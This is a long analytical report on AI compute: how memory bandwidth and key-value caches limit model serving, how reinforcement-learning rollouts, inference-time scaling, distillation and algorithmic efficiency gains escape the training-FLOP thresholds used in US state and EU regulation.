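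Faster arithmetic would not speed up the model's output. Reddi simulated an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model writing for one user on an A100. Raising the memory bandwidth by 10% cut the time per token by 8.8%, while raising the peak FLOP/s by 10% did not change it. The second result is partly built in, because the simulation sets the speed by the lower of the two limits, so raising the higher one has no effect. Real chips do not switch so cleanly between the limits, but a task running at under 1% of peak FLOP/s is far from the point where this simplification would matter.

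Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar figure in *FengHuang* by analyzing models. In Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, they found that decode requires a chip to read roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill. They also simulated a server in which four chips shared a large pool of extra memory, and it performed about as well as an ordinary server with eight H200s. If that holds on real hardware, half of the ordinary server's arithmetic capacity was surplus. The researchers work at Microsoft and were arguing for their own memory design, so the exact saving deserves some caution.

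Prefill is not always compute-bound. Li and colleagues found that it has been moving towards the memory limit as developers build sparser mixture-of-experts models, which do less arithmetic for each byte of parameters they read.

### The key-value cache

Decode also has to keep track of the conversation so far. To choose the next token, the attention step compares the current token with every earlier one, using two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that the model worked out when it first processed each of those tokens. Working them out again for every new token would waste a great deal of arithmetic, so the chip stores them. This store is the key-value cache, and Patel and Singh give its size for one user:

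cache bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The heads are parallel copies of the attention step, and each can pick up a different relation between tokens. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers per layer, so in 16-bit format each token of conversation takes about 330 kilobytes of memory. A conversation of 4,000 tokens takes 1.3 gigabytes, and one of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, takes 42.9 gigabytes. The parameters take 140 gigabytes.

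The cache takes up HBM that could hold parameters, and the chip has to read it again for each new token, which uses bandwidth. All the users of a chip can share one copy of the parameters, but each needs a separate cache. The caches for four users with conversations of 128,000 tokens would fill more memory than Llama 3 does.

Model designers have tried to shrink the cache of keys and values. In GPT-3, every attention head kept its own, and at 128,000 tokens (far more than GPT-3 could accept) the cache would have reached 618 gigabytes, nearly twice the size of the model. In Llama 3, groups of heads share keys and values. DeepSeek compresses the keys and values together, which makes the cache about ten times smaller than in the older design. Patel and Singh see these changes as a response to the hardware, in which designers gave up some simplicity to save memory bandwidth.

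Longer conversations have used up much of the saving. According to Li and colleagues, the longest text a model could handle grew from 8,000 tokens in Grok-1 to 128,000 in Qwen3 and 160,000 in DeepSeek's models. Ma and Patterson add that models that reason at length before answering also need more memory, because every token of reasoning goes into the cache.

### Serving many users at once

Companies seldom give a chip to one user. They group requests into a batch, and the chip then reads the parameters once and writes one token for everybody. Reddi gives the time for one such step:

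step time = (parameter bytes + users × cache bytes per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

The table applies this to the 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, with the cache in 16-bit format. The H200 has faster memory than the H100, and 141 gigabytes of it instead of 80. The figures are upper limits, because they assume that the chips reach their full bandwidth and keep nothing else in memory.

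| Chip and length of each conversation | Users that fit | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one user, cache ignored | 1 | 48 | 48 | 0.7% |
| H100, 4,000 tokens | 7 | 42 | 295 | 4% |
| H200, 4,000 tokens | 52 | 34 | 1,780 | 25% |
| H200, 32,000 tokens | 6 | 36 | 214 | 3% |

The H100 does six times as much arithmetic with seven users as with one, and each user waits only slightly longer for a token, but its memory then has no room for more users. The H200 can fit 52 users and generates six times as many tokens as the H100, although the two chips would take the same time on a task limited only by arithmetic. Because memory limits serving more than arithmetic does in these cases, a chip with weak arithmetic and fast memory, such as the H20 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, can also serve models well.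 When the conversations grow to 32,000 tokens, the H200 loses almost all of its advantage and falls back to 3% of peak.

Unlimited memory space would not close the gap, because serving more users spreads out the time spent reading the parameters but not the time spent reading each user's cache. An H100's total output can never exceed its memory bandwidth divided by the size of one user's cache. That limit is about 2,500 tokens per second for conversations of 4,000 tokens but only 78 for conversations of 128,000, not much better than the 48 the chip reaches with a single short conversation. Patel and Singh likewise note that the attention step stays memory-bound at any batch size. The feed-forward layers, the other main part of the model, have no cache and can become compute-bound.

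Batching also slows down each user, and customers will wait only so long. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off between the cost of a token and the speed at which one user receives it, with limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth and the network. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, a chip handled 982 tokens per second, read and written together, when each user had to receive 50 tokens per second. Without that requirement, the best set-up reached 2,965. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* gives 1,779 and 15,868 for a newer chip. The B300 was therefore more than five times as fast as the H200 without the speed requirement, and 1.8 times as fast with it. The B300 has about 1.7 times the memory bandwidth, so the 1.8 figure is about what a memory limit would produce, though the match may be partly luck because the two tests did not use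 identical software and number formats.

Large operators get much more throughput from each chip than it would deliver serving one user. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 96 H100s that ran prefill and decode on separate chips so that neither interrupted the other. The system generated 22,300 tokens per second per eight-chip server, or about 2,800 per chip. DeepSeek's model has 671 billion parameters and leaves up to 95% of them idle on any one token, so each token takes roughly 7 × 10^10 operations. By that estimate, each chip performed about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a fifth of its 16-bit peak and half of what it would do in pretraining.

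That result used prompts of 2,000 tokens and a model with a compressed cache, both of which make decode easier. Reddi's default assumption for decode is lower, at under 10% of peak, compared with 30–45% for large training runs. An hour of decode in a well-run service probably performs two to ten times fewer operations than an hour of pretraining. The factor of 60 applies to the extreme case of a single user.

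### Reinforcement learning is mostly inference

Most of this affects training as well as the companies that sell access to models, because training now includes a great deal of decode. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its attempts at each task by decode, in a stage called the rollout. This stage cannot use a fixed store of text, as pretraining does, because the model generating the attempts changes after each update.

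*INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on an open model with more than 100 billion parameters, describes one such run. Each update took about 25 minutes and used 4,096 attempts, 16 at each of 256 tasks, with up to 65,536 tokens per attempt. The developers found that the work went fastest when 128 of their 480 H200s updated the model and the other 352 generated attempts.

Measurements of the share of training spent on rollouts vary widely. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that rollouts took 91% of training time on mathematics and 84% on code, with attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, the share passed 95%. *SortedRL* (2026) puts rollouts at 70% of computing resources for attempts of up to 16,000 tokens and names HBM bandwidth as the main limit on their speed. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey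 by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, collected earlier figures of 70%, 85% and over 90%, but its own test found 49% with shorter answers, rising to 58% as the answers grew longer.

Memory explains only part of that time. Attempts differ greatly in length, and in the simplest systems the update can't start until the longest attempt finishes, so the other chips sit idle. Newer systems reduce this waiting by letting generation and training overlap. But long attempts are still slow because the model writes them one token at a time, and memory limits how fast it can do that.

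Adding chips is therefore an expensive way to speed up rollouts. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to fix software bugs, using 8 chips for the updates and 16 or more for the rollouts. Going from 16 rollout chips to 24 cut the rollout time by only 10%. Each chip had fewer attempts to write but still had to read all the parameters for every token, so it lost some of the benefit of batching. They estimated that even with unlimited chips, the rollout would have taken 216 seconds and the update 164.

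Agents do more prefill because they work in many short turns and read the results of each action. *ROSE* (2026) found that extra chips helped more in training agents than in training with single long answers, because reading the new material is compute-heavy. Zhu and colleagues measured both phases in a larger model on the same kind of task. Over the period they examined, prefill handled 96.7% of the tokens in 26% of the time, and decode produced the other 3.3% in the remaining 74%. If a token takes about the same arithmetic in either phase, decode used nearly three-quarters of the chip time for about a thirtieth of the operations.

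The formula for training FLOP can be used to estimate how generation in reinforcement learning affects the legal count. The developer uses two operations per parameter to generate each token of an attempt, then the usual six to train on it. If the developer trains once on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. The count then reflects chip time only if generation also takes a quarter of the chip time.

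Generation took 73% of the chips in the INTELLECT-3 run. If the chips doing the updates were as busy as in pretraining, the run would have recorded about 2.8 times fewer operations than the same chips would have over the same period of pretraining. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that used 16 of 24 chips for generation, which gives a factor of 2.3. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), on training a 397-billion-parameter model to operate a computer, reports an even split of 512 H200s, which gives 1.5. In *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), another project on computer use, only 8 of 32 chips generated attempts. That is a quarter, so the count would be right. Models that operate computers read many screenshots and write short commands, which may be why these two projects needed fewer chips for generation. At the other end, the 91% in *History Rhymes* would give a factor of about eight.

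These factors are rough, since developers discard some attempts, train on others more than once, and leave chips idle. They are much smaller than 60 because an RL system writes thousands of attempts at once and nobody is waiting for an answer, so the developer can use large batches.

They can still distort a total. Suppose a developer pretrains a model for 50 days on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, then spends another 50 days on reinforcement learning with the same split of chips as INTELLECT-3. Pretraining adds about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP and reinforcement learning about 6 × 10^25, so half of the chip time produces about a quarter of the count. The total is a third smaller than it would be if the developer had spent all 100 days pretraining on the same cluster.

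### Memory and the size of a model

Memory also affects how large a model a company can offer. A model that does not fit on one chip must be split across several, which then exchange small messages at every layer for each token during decode. Ma and Patterson point out that the delay on the link matters more than its bandwidth for such messages, whereas bandwidth usually matters more in training. Operators therefore try to keep a model inside one scale-up domain, the group of chips joined by the fastest links. This domain has 8 chips in an H100 server, 72 in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, and at least 256 in Google's Ironwood system.

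Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of AI compute and model sizes, argues that the total HBM in a scale-up domain, rather than the HBM on each chip, limits how large a model companies can serve at a reasonable speed and price. The limit applies to all of a model's parameters, including those not used to process a given token.

He starts from a target speed of 80 tokens per second for each user. He assumes that operators triple the speed with speculative decoding, in which a cheap method guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together. That leaves 37.5 milliseconds for each pass through the model. He gives half of the memory to parameters and half to the cache, and lets the model stretch across several domains, which handle its layers in turn. A request then has to wait while each domain reads its parameters, and while the chips read that request's share of the cache.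 For N domains, the wait is

time per pass = (N + 1) ÷ 2 × the time to read one chip's whole memory

An Nvidia GB200 chip reads its whole memory in about 24 milliseconds, so at most two racks fit within the limit. Half of the memory in two racks is about 14 terabytes, which holds roughly 27 trillion parameters at 4 bits each. The table shows his estimates for several generations of Nvidia hardware, along with the year he expects companies to have enough of each system to serve a flagship model.

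| System | Year | HBM per domain (terabytes) | Domains he allows | Largest model (trillion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server of 8 H100s | 2023 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Server of 8 H200s | 2024 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Rack of 72 GB200s | 2025 | 14 | 2 | 27 |
| Rack of 72 GB300s | 2026 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Rack of 72 Rubins | 2027 | 20 | 4 | 83 |

The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200 but no more bandwidth, so reading its full memory takes longer and the largest model it can serve at this speed is smaller. Serving larger models at the same speed requires more bandwidth as well as more memory.

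The limit matters only if a developer would otherwise choose a larger model. Nesov estimates that the best model size for a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, typical of the largest in 2024, was about 4 trillion parameters, three times what servers could then handle. In his account, developers in 2024 either trained smaller models than their compute justified or offered slow and expensive ones. For 2026 he puts the best size at about 10 trillion parameters, well within the limit, and from 2028 he expects pretraining compute to be the tighter constraint. These estimates rest on guesses about training runs that the companies have not described. Nesov has also revised his estimates, having earlier expected that Nvidia's hardware would not handle 30 trillion parameters efficiently until about 2029.

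He acknowledges that a model does not have to fit inside one domain, and that using a few domains has little effect on performance. Performance suffers when a model needs so many domains that slow links must carry traffic that would otherwise use fast ones. He estimates, for example, that a model with about 7 trillion parameters would need five servers with eight B200s each and could generate at most 44 tokens per second for each user.

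Some operators have gone further than Nesov's rule allows. The LMSYS system spread DeepSeek's experts across several servers, and DeepSeek itself has reported decoding on at least 320 chips in 40 servers. These systems used large batches, and DeepSeek's model is small next to 2026 frontier models. Nesov accepts that the method works for DeepSeek but doubts that it will work for the largest models without making them slower or more expensive. Nobody has published a test at that scale, so his figures are better read as sizes beyond which serving becomes expensive.

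The FLOP count doesn't reflect this limit because it depends only on active parameters. Nesov estimates from published experiments that a mixture-of-experts model with eight times as many parameters as it uses per token learns as well as an ordinary model trained with three times the compute. With thirty times as many, it learns as well as an ordinary model trained with about six times the compute. A developer with enough memory in each domain to serve the sparser design could therefore get about twice as much out of the same 10^26 operations as a developer who could serve only the denser one. The same memory would speed up reinforcement learning, since the model has to generate its own attempts on hardware that can hold it.

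## How much capability comes from computation the thresholds do not count?

A trained model usually scores higher, with no change to its parameters, if it writes out more reasoning before answering or if it attempts a problem many times and the operator keeps the best attempt. Researchers call this inference-time scaling. None of the thresholds counts the extra operations unless the output is used in training.

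Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, distinguish sequential scaling, in which the model extends one line of reasoning, from parallel scaling, in which it makes several independent attempts. A longer line of reasoning lets the model break a problem into steps, notice mistakes and change course. Over a certain range, its score tends to rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the compute it uses:

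score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here a and b are constants for a given model and test, and each further gain of b points takes ten times as many tokens.

Parallel attempts need some way to choose among the results. The operator can take the most common answer, or have a checker pick the best one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the checker never errs, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

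1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. A model that solves it 0.1% of the time has only a 5% chance in 50 attempts, and needs about 3,000 to reach 95%. If a model has no chance of solving the problem, extra attempts don't help. These figures are optimistic because they treat attempts as independent, while attempts by one model tend to share the same mistakes. Repeated attempts work best where answers are easy to check, as with a program that must pass a set of tests, because the correct attempt still has to be picked out from the rest.

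Agents combine the two forms. An agent acts, reads the result and acts again, and it can hand parts of a job to other copies of the model. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap* that one such task can take hundreds of model calls, and that the combined inference can far exceed the compute used in training. Inference exceeds training compute only when added up over many tasks. A model with a trillion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so a task of ten million tokens takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Matching the European threshold would take half a million such tasks.

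### The exchange rate between training and inference

Before reasoning models existed, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated for Epoch AI that a developer could cut training compute by about a factor of 10 and get similar performance by using 10 to 100 times more compute in inference. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* estimates that this trade works over a span of a few orders of magnitude, beyond which returns diminish in either direction.

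*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checked the estimate against newer models by grouping published benchmark results by training compute and tokens used. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. The difference is a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though the article reports 1.4.

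Counting tokens probably overstates the extra computation, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. If developers follow the standard pretraining recipe and increase active parameters with the square root of training compute, the models in the lower group were about a third the size. Fourteen times the tokens would then require only about 4.5 times the operations.

In the same data, scores levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every half-year of releases, and models trained with more compute scored higher at every token budget. Training compute may not explain all of that second result, because models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and to have better data. Comparing gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, avoids most of this problem. OpenAI used nine times as much compute to train the larger model, which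 scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. The larger model also gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test of tool use. Extra inference seems to help most when a strong model works on hard problems, whereas a developer using it to replace training would want it to help weaker models most.

However, Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens at which scores peaked had generally grown over time.

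### Score against spending

ARC Prize, an organisation that tests models on unfamiliar puzzles, publishes the cost of each test alongside the score. According to the notes to its *Leaderboard*, scores typically level off as thinking time increases. In its most detailed recent measurement, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model had to work out the rules of small games without instructions. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, with two versions of the software that connects it to the games. The standard version carries forward only the notes the model writes, while OpenAI's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

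| Reasoning effort | Score, standard software | Cost of run | Score, OpenAI's software | Cost of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

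The same model, with the same training compute, scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%. Spending does not explain the range. On the standard software, the run at maximum effort was the cheapest of the six, probably because a model that reasons well before each move wastes fewer moves. The largest gain came from changing the software around the model, which also halved the total tokens used on games the model solved with both versions.

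An evaluator who tested only one configuration could therefore badly misjudge the model. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess risk. This requirement applies only to models that the law already treats as posing systemic risk.

### Did recent progress come mostly from inference?

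AI capability, as measured by the best score on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived at roughly the same time as this speedup.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet that he took to be its base. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the length of its answers and drew a line through the points. The gap between this line and the base model's score, measured at the base model's answer length, is the gain from reinforcement learning alone, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

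| Benchmark | Gain at equal answer length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the mathematics benchmark in the first row, the longest answers took 30 times as many tokens, and so cost 30 times as much.

This comparison covers one pair of models from one company, on three tests with clear right answers. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated a roughly even split from the same data. Ord's method is better because it corrects for the reasoning model writing longer answers even with its reasoning switched off. Reinforcement learning taught the model to use long answers productively, so the percentages don't mean that the base model could have achieved most of the gain by writing more. The computation for that training does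 count under the state laws.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) argued that scaling up reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to improve models, that the growth of pretraining had stalled, and that more of future progress would have to come from inference. His main evidence was a pair of charts from OpenAI's launch of o1, its first reasoning model. A hundred times more inference raised the model's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a gain from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

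Critics dispute different parts of Ord's argument. On pretraining, they say that the scaling laws never broke and that developers held back partly because the servers of 2024 could not run larger models cheaply, which fits Vladimir Nesov's estimates of model size. Ord largely accepts this but argues that each tenfold increase in compute had begun to bring fewer practical gains and that the yearly increases had slowed. New hardware has since made larger models practical to serve, so his description of a stall may not fit later models as well as it fits 2024 and 2025.

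Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data on reinforcement learning thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and a better training algorithm can change the slope considerably. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of a standard one.

Another objection is that not all growth in token use is inference scaling. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* notes that a model uses more tokens on a ten-hour job than on a one-hour job, just as a person would need more time. It argues that only a rise in cost relative to what a human would charge for the same task should count. By that standard, it suggests, most progress in 2025 came from better models. Cost data for the evaluator METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, are consistent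 with this. For the tasks that each model completed near the limit of its ability, computation cost about 3% of a human's pay, and that share did not rise from one model to the next.

Ord agrees that this ratio is what matters but disputes whether it has stayed flat. He and Epoch AI both accept that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that the user pays for those outputs every time. Epoch AI also grants that, for tasks a model can solve at all, adding inference often beats adding reinforcement learning. The two disagree about how much training still contributes and how long the extra cost lasts.

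Two models trained with nearly the same amount of compute can score 30 or 40 points apart on mathematics and science questions, depending on how long they reason. This is a problem for the thresholds whichever side is right about the trend.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer runs a strong model, the "teacher", on a large set of problems and records its reasoning and answers. The developer then trains a smaller model, the "student", to produce the same text. Because the student trains on reasoning the teacher has already produced, it can learn a skill with far less computation than the teacher needed.

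The student's total includes the operations used to adjust its own parameters but not those used to train the teacher. Only the EU clearly counts the operations used to generate the student's training text. A student can therefore be much more capable than its total suggests. Several other additions that use little compute can also raise a model's capability.

Epoch AI describes two limits of distillation. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle overall and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so their scores may overstate their abilities. There is also probably a size below which a model cannot become a good general agent, whatever model it is distilled from.

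Distillation becomes more powerful if a developer repeats it. DeepMind's 2017 Go program, AlphaGo Zero, used a neural network to guide a search through thousands of possible continuations, which made it play much better than the network could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to choose the searched moves directly, and repeated the process with the improved network. This turned computation used for inference into skill that the network kept even without search. Ord reports that after 40 days and 29 million games, the network alone had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional. With search, the program reached 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best humans.

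It is uncertain whether this works for language models in general. Ord wrote in 2025 that no laboratory had visibly succeeded with it and that the process might stall quickly. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are in place, mainly because running models has become cheap, but cannot see from outside whether anyone has the full cycle running.

### Recurring costs as a limit

People who defend the thresholds answer that developers pay for training once but for inference with every use. If a model needs 100 times more inference to reach a given ability, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of it. Ord makes this point himself, and does not think regulators should abandon the thresholds. When o3, the successor to o1, first did well on ARC Prize's puzzles in late 2024, its cheaper mode cost $27 per task, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score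 on ARC-AGI-Pub*, compared with about $5 for a person.

The defenders add that a strong base model is still necessary, and the evidence supports this. The success formula gives zero when p is zero, the gpt-oss comparison favoured the larger model throughout, and ARC Prize judged that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to o3's result.

The cost argument is weaker, because the cost of a given ability falls quickly. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that it falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. For a broad index of benchmarks, Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is that the cost falls 73-fold per year, although the estimates vary wildly with the method. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026)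 reported that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

If prices fall at Epoch AI's rate, an ability that costs 100 times too much for wide use becomes affordable in two to three years. That delay is useful to regulators, but it doesn't apply to a user who needs only a few answers and can pay for them.

The cost argument is weakest for a well-funded developer that uses its own models internally. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s. LMSYS generated about 2,800 tokens per second per GPU with DeepSeek's model. If the developer's model has ten times as many active parameters and runs at a tenth of that speed, the cluster would still produce 2.4 × 10^12 tokens a day. That is enough to make a hundred attempts of ten million tokens each on 2,400 problems every day, and few research groups have that many problems worth so much effort. The cluster would also perform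 about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day, passing the American threshold of 10^26 every two months, but none of this computation would count unless the output went into training.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6 times, so added hardware does not account for all of the growth.

A developer this rich has probably trained its base model well beyond 10^26 operations, so the state laws already apply to it, including their requirement to summarise risks from internal use. The count identifies the right company but reveals little about what it can do in-house. Ord warns that firms could make their best models considerably more capable without outsiders knowing, because he reads EU oversight as starting only when a model reaches the market. Ansari cites a legal analysis under which the AI Act covers internal use with narrow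 exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what the Act's duties require once a model is running.

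## How fast does a fixed number of operations come to buy more capability?

Researchers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations, such as a better rule for adjusting the parameters or a cleaner mix of training text. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 can therefore do much more than one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2023, but both count the same under a fixed compute threshold.

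Effective compute puts both models on one scale:

effective compute = FLOP used × algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference date

If efficiency triples every year, 10^26 FLOP achieves after one year what would have taken 3 × 10^26 at the start. A model that took 10^26 FLOP to train takes 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, and 10^25 after two years and one month. A developer can then match a model trained at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP while staying at the European threshold of 10^25.

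President Biden's order set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. If efficiency has tripled every year since, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP then would take about 3 × 10^24 in December 2026, about a third of the European threshold.

More generally, if the compute needed for a given capability falls g-fold each year, it falls tenfold in 1 ÷ log₁₀(g) years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year for what took 10^26 FLOP | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
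|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7 months |

The first and last rows are the two ends of the range of published estimates in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. California's yearly review of its definition could roughly keep up with the slowest rate. At the fastest rate, the threshold would be off by a factor of 60 by the next review.

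### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimate of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the training compute needed to reach a given loss on standard collections of text halved about every eight months, which is a gain of 2^(12/8), or 2.8 times, a year. The method covers only pretraining, so it barely captures gains from better reinforcement learning or from training a small model on a large one's answers.

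Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate, at the top of the range, holds a benchmark score fixed instead of a loss. He sorted models into bands by their score on an index that combines many tests. Within each band he kept only the models that used less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line to their compute and release dates. The slopes of these lines imply that the compute needed to reach a given band fell nearly 60-fold a year on a weighted average across bands, with a median of 16-fold.

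The results for single bands ranged from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, which a critic took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were skewing the result, since their developers are widely thought to have made up for weak algorithms with huge amounts of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. Scher's best guess was about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 200-fold. That range is too wide to set a threshold by, but Scher and the critic agreed that 3-fold was too low for what he was measuring.

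Some of the difference between the two methods is real progress that loss does not measure, and some is probably not real. Developers are more likely to have trained later models with the benchmarks in mind, or on text that contains the test questions. Later models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, so the extra compute needed each time someone uses them offsets part of the saving in training.

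Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much capability improves when loss stays the same. He used each model's release date and the loss of its base model to predict the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a combined score from many benchmarks). Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models' scores rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (35% to 75%, allowing for error) came from something other than a lower loss. The release date stands in for everything else that changed over those 18 months, including longer answers and more reinforcement learning. The state laws count the operations used for reinforcement learning, so not all of that half is a gain in efficiency. Ivanov is also unsure whether the figure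 holds for closed models.

### The frontier and the followers

Frontier developers use better algorithms as well as more operations. If the compute of the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated, and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Legal thresholds count only operations, so over two years the legal count would rise 16-fold while effective compute rose 144-fold.

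Catching up to a capability level is easier than reaching it first. Someone else has already shown that the level is reachable, and the first model to reach it may have used more compute than necessary. The follower can also copy published methods or distil a stronger model. Scher's critic therefore wanted separate rates for catching up with models like Grok 3 and with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The two forecasts were fairly close. The critic expected the training compute needed to match one DeepSeek model from September 2025 to fall about 13-fold in a year.

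In September 2026 Epoch AI also found a 13-fold yearly fall, but in the price of reaching a given benchmark score. The match is a coincidence. The price depends on the number of tokens the model writes, the model's size, how well its operator batches requests, and the seller's margin, so it can drop sharply while training efficiency stays the same. Cheaper hardware explains little of the fall. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) puts the growth in chips' training performance per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. If inference performance per dollar grows at a similar rate, other factors account for a tenfold yearly fall.

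The follower's rate determines how soon a dangerous capability reaches developers below the threshold. The frontier rate determines how much more capable the best models are than expected from their operation counts. Neither rate has a precise published value.

### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders have had to base all these estimates on open models and on guesses about closed ones. In November 2026, OpenAI released some of its own data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which shows how the pretraining loss of the company's models has changed since GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt this loss as a shared measure of progress.

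The measure is log-perplexity. A model reads a text it has not trained on and gives a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation, which looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

log-perplexity = −(average of ln p over all tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gives the right token. If that were always 48%, the model would score 0.73. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 (*OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發*, 2026).

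OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results in their METR post *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since widened this estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

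The scaling law from the first section gives a rough idea of how much effective compute such a change would represent. It puts loss in proportion to C^(−0.05), so the ratio between two losses, raised to the 20th power, gives the ratio between two amounts of effective compute. Suppose a model's loss falls in one year from 0.888 to 0.732, which is the fast rate:

(0.888 ÷ 0.732)^20 ≈ 48

A year at the slow rate from the same starting point gives growth of only about 1.7 times. The general trends imply twelvefold growth, which is far more than the slow period shows and far less than the fast one does. The exponent was estimated in 2020 on a different kind of text, so the 48 could easily be wrong by a large factor. The mismatch in the earlier years remains unexplained.

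One possible explanation for the steep part of the curve is a single catch-up by OpenAI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once, on chips it already had. If so, projecting the steep part forward would be a mistake. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat. The explanation fits the dates well, but it relies on what industry observers believe about OpenAI's training runs.

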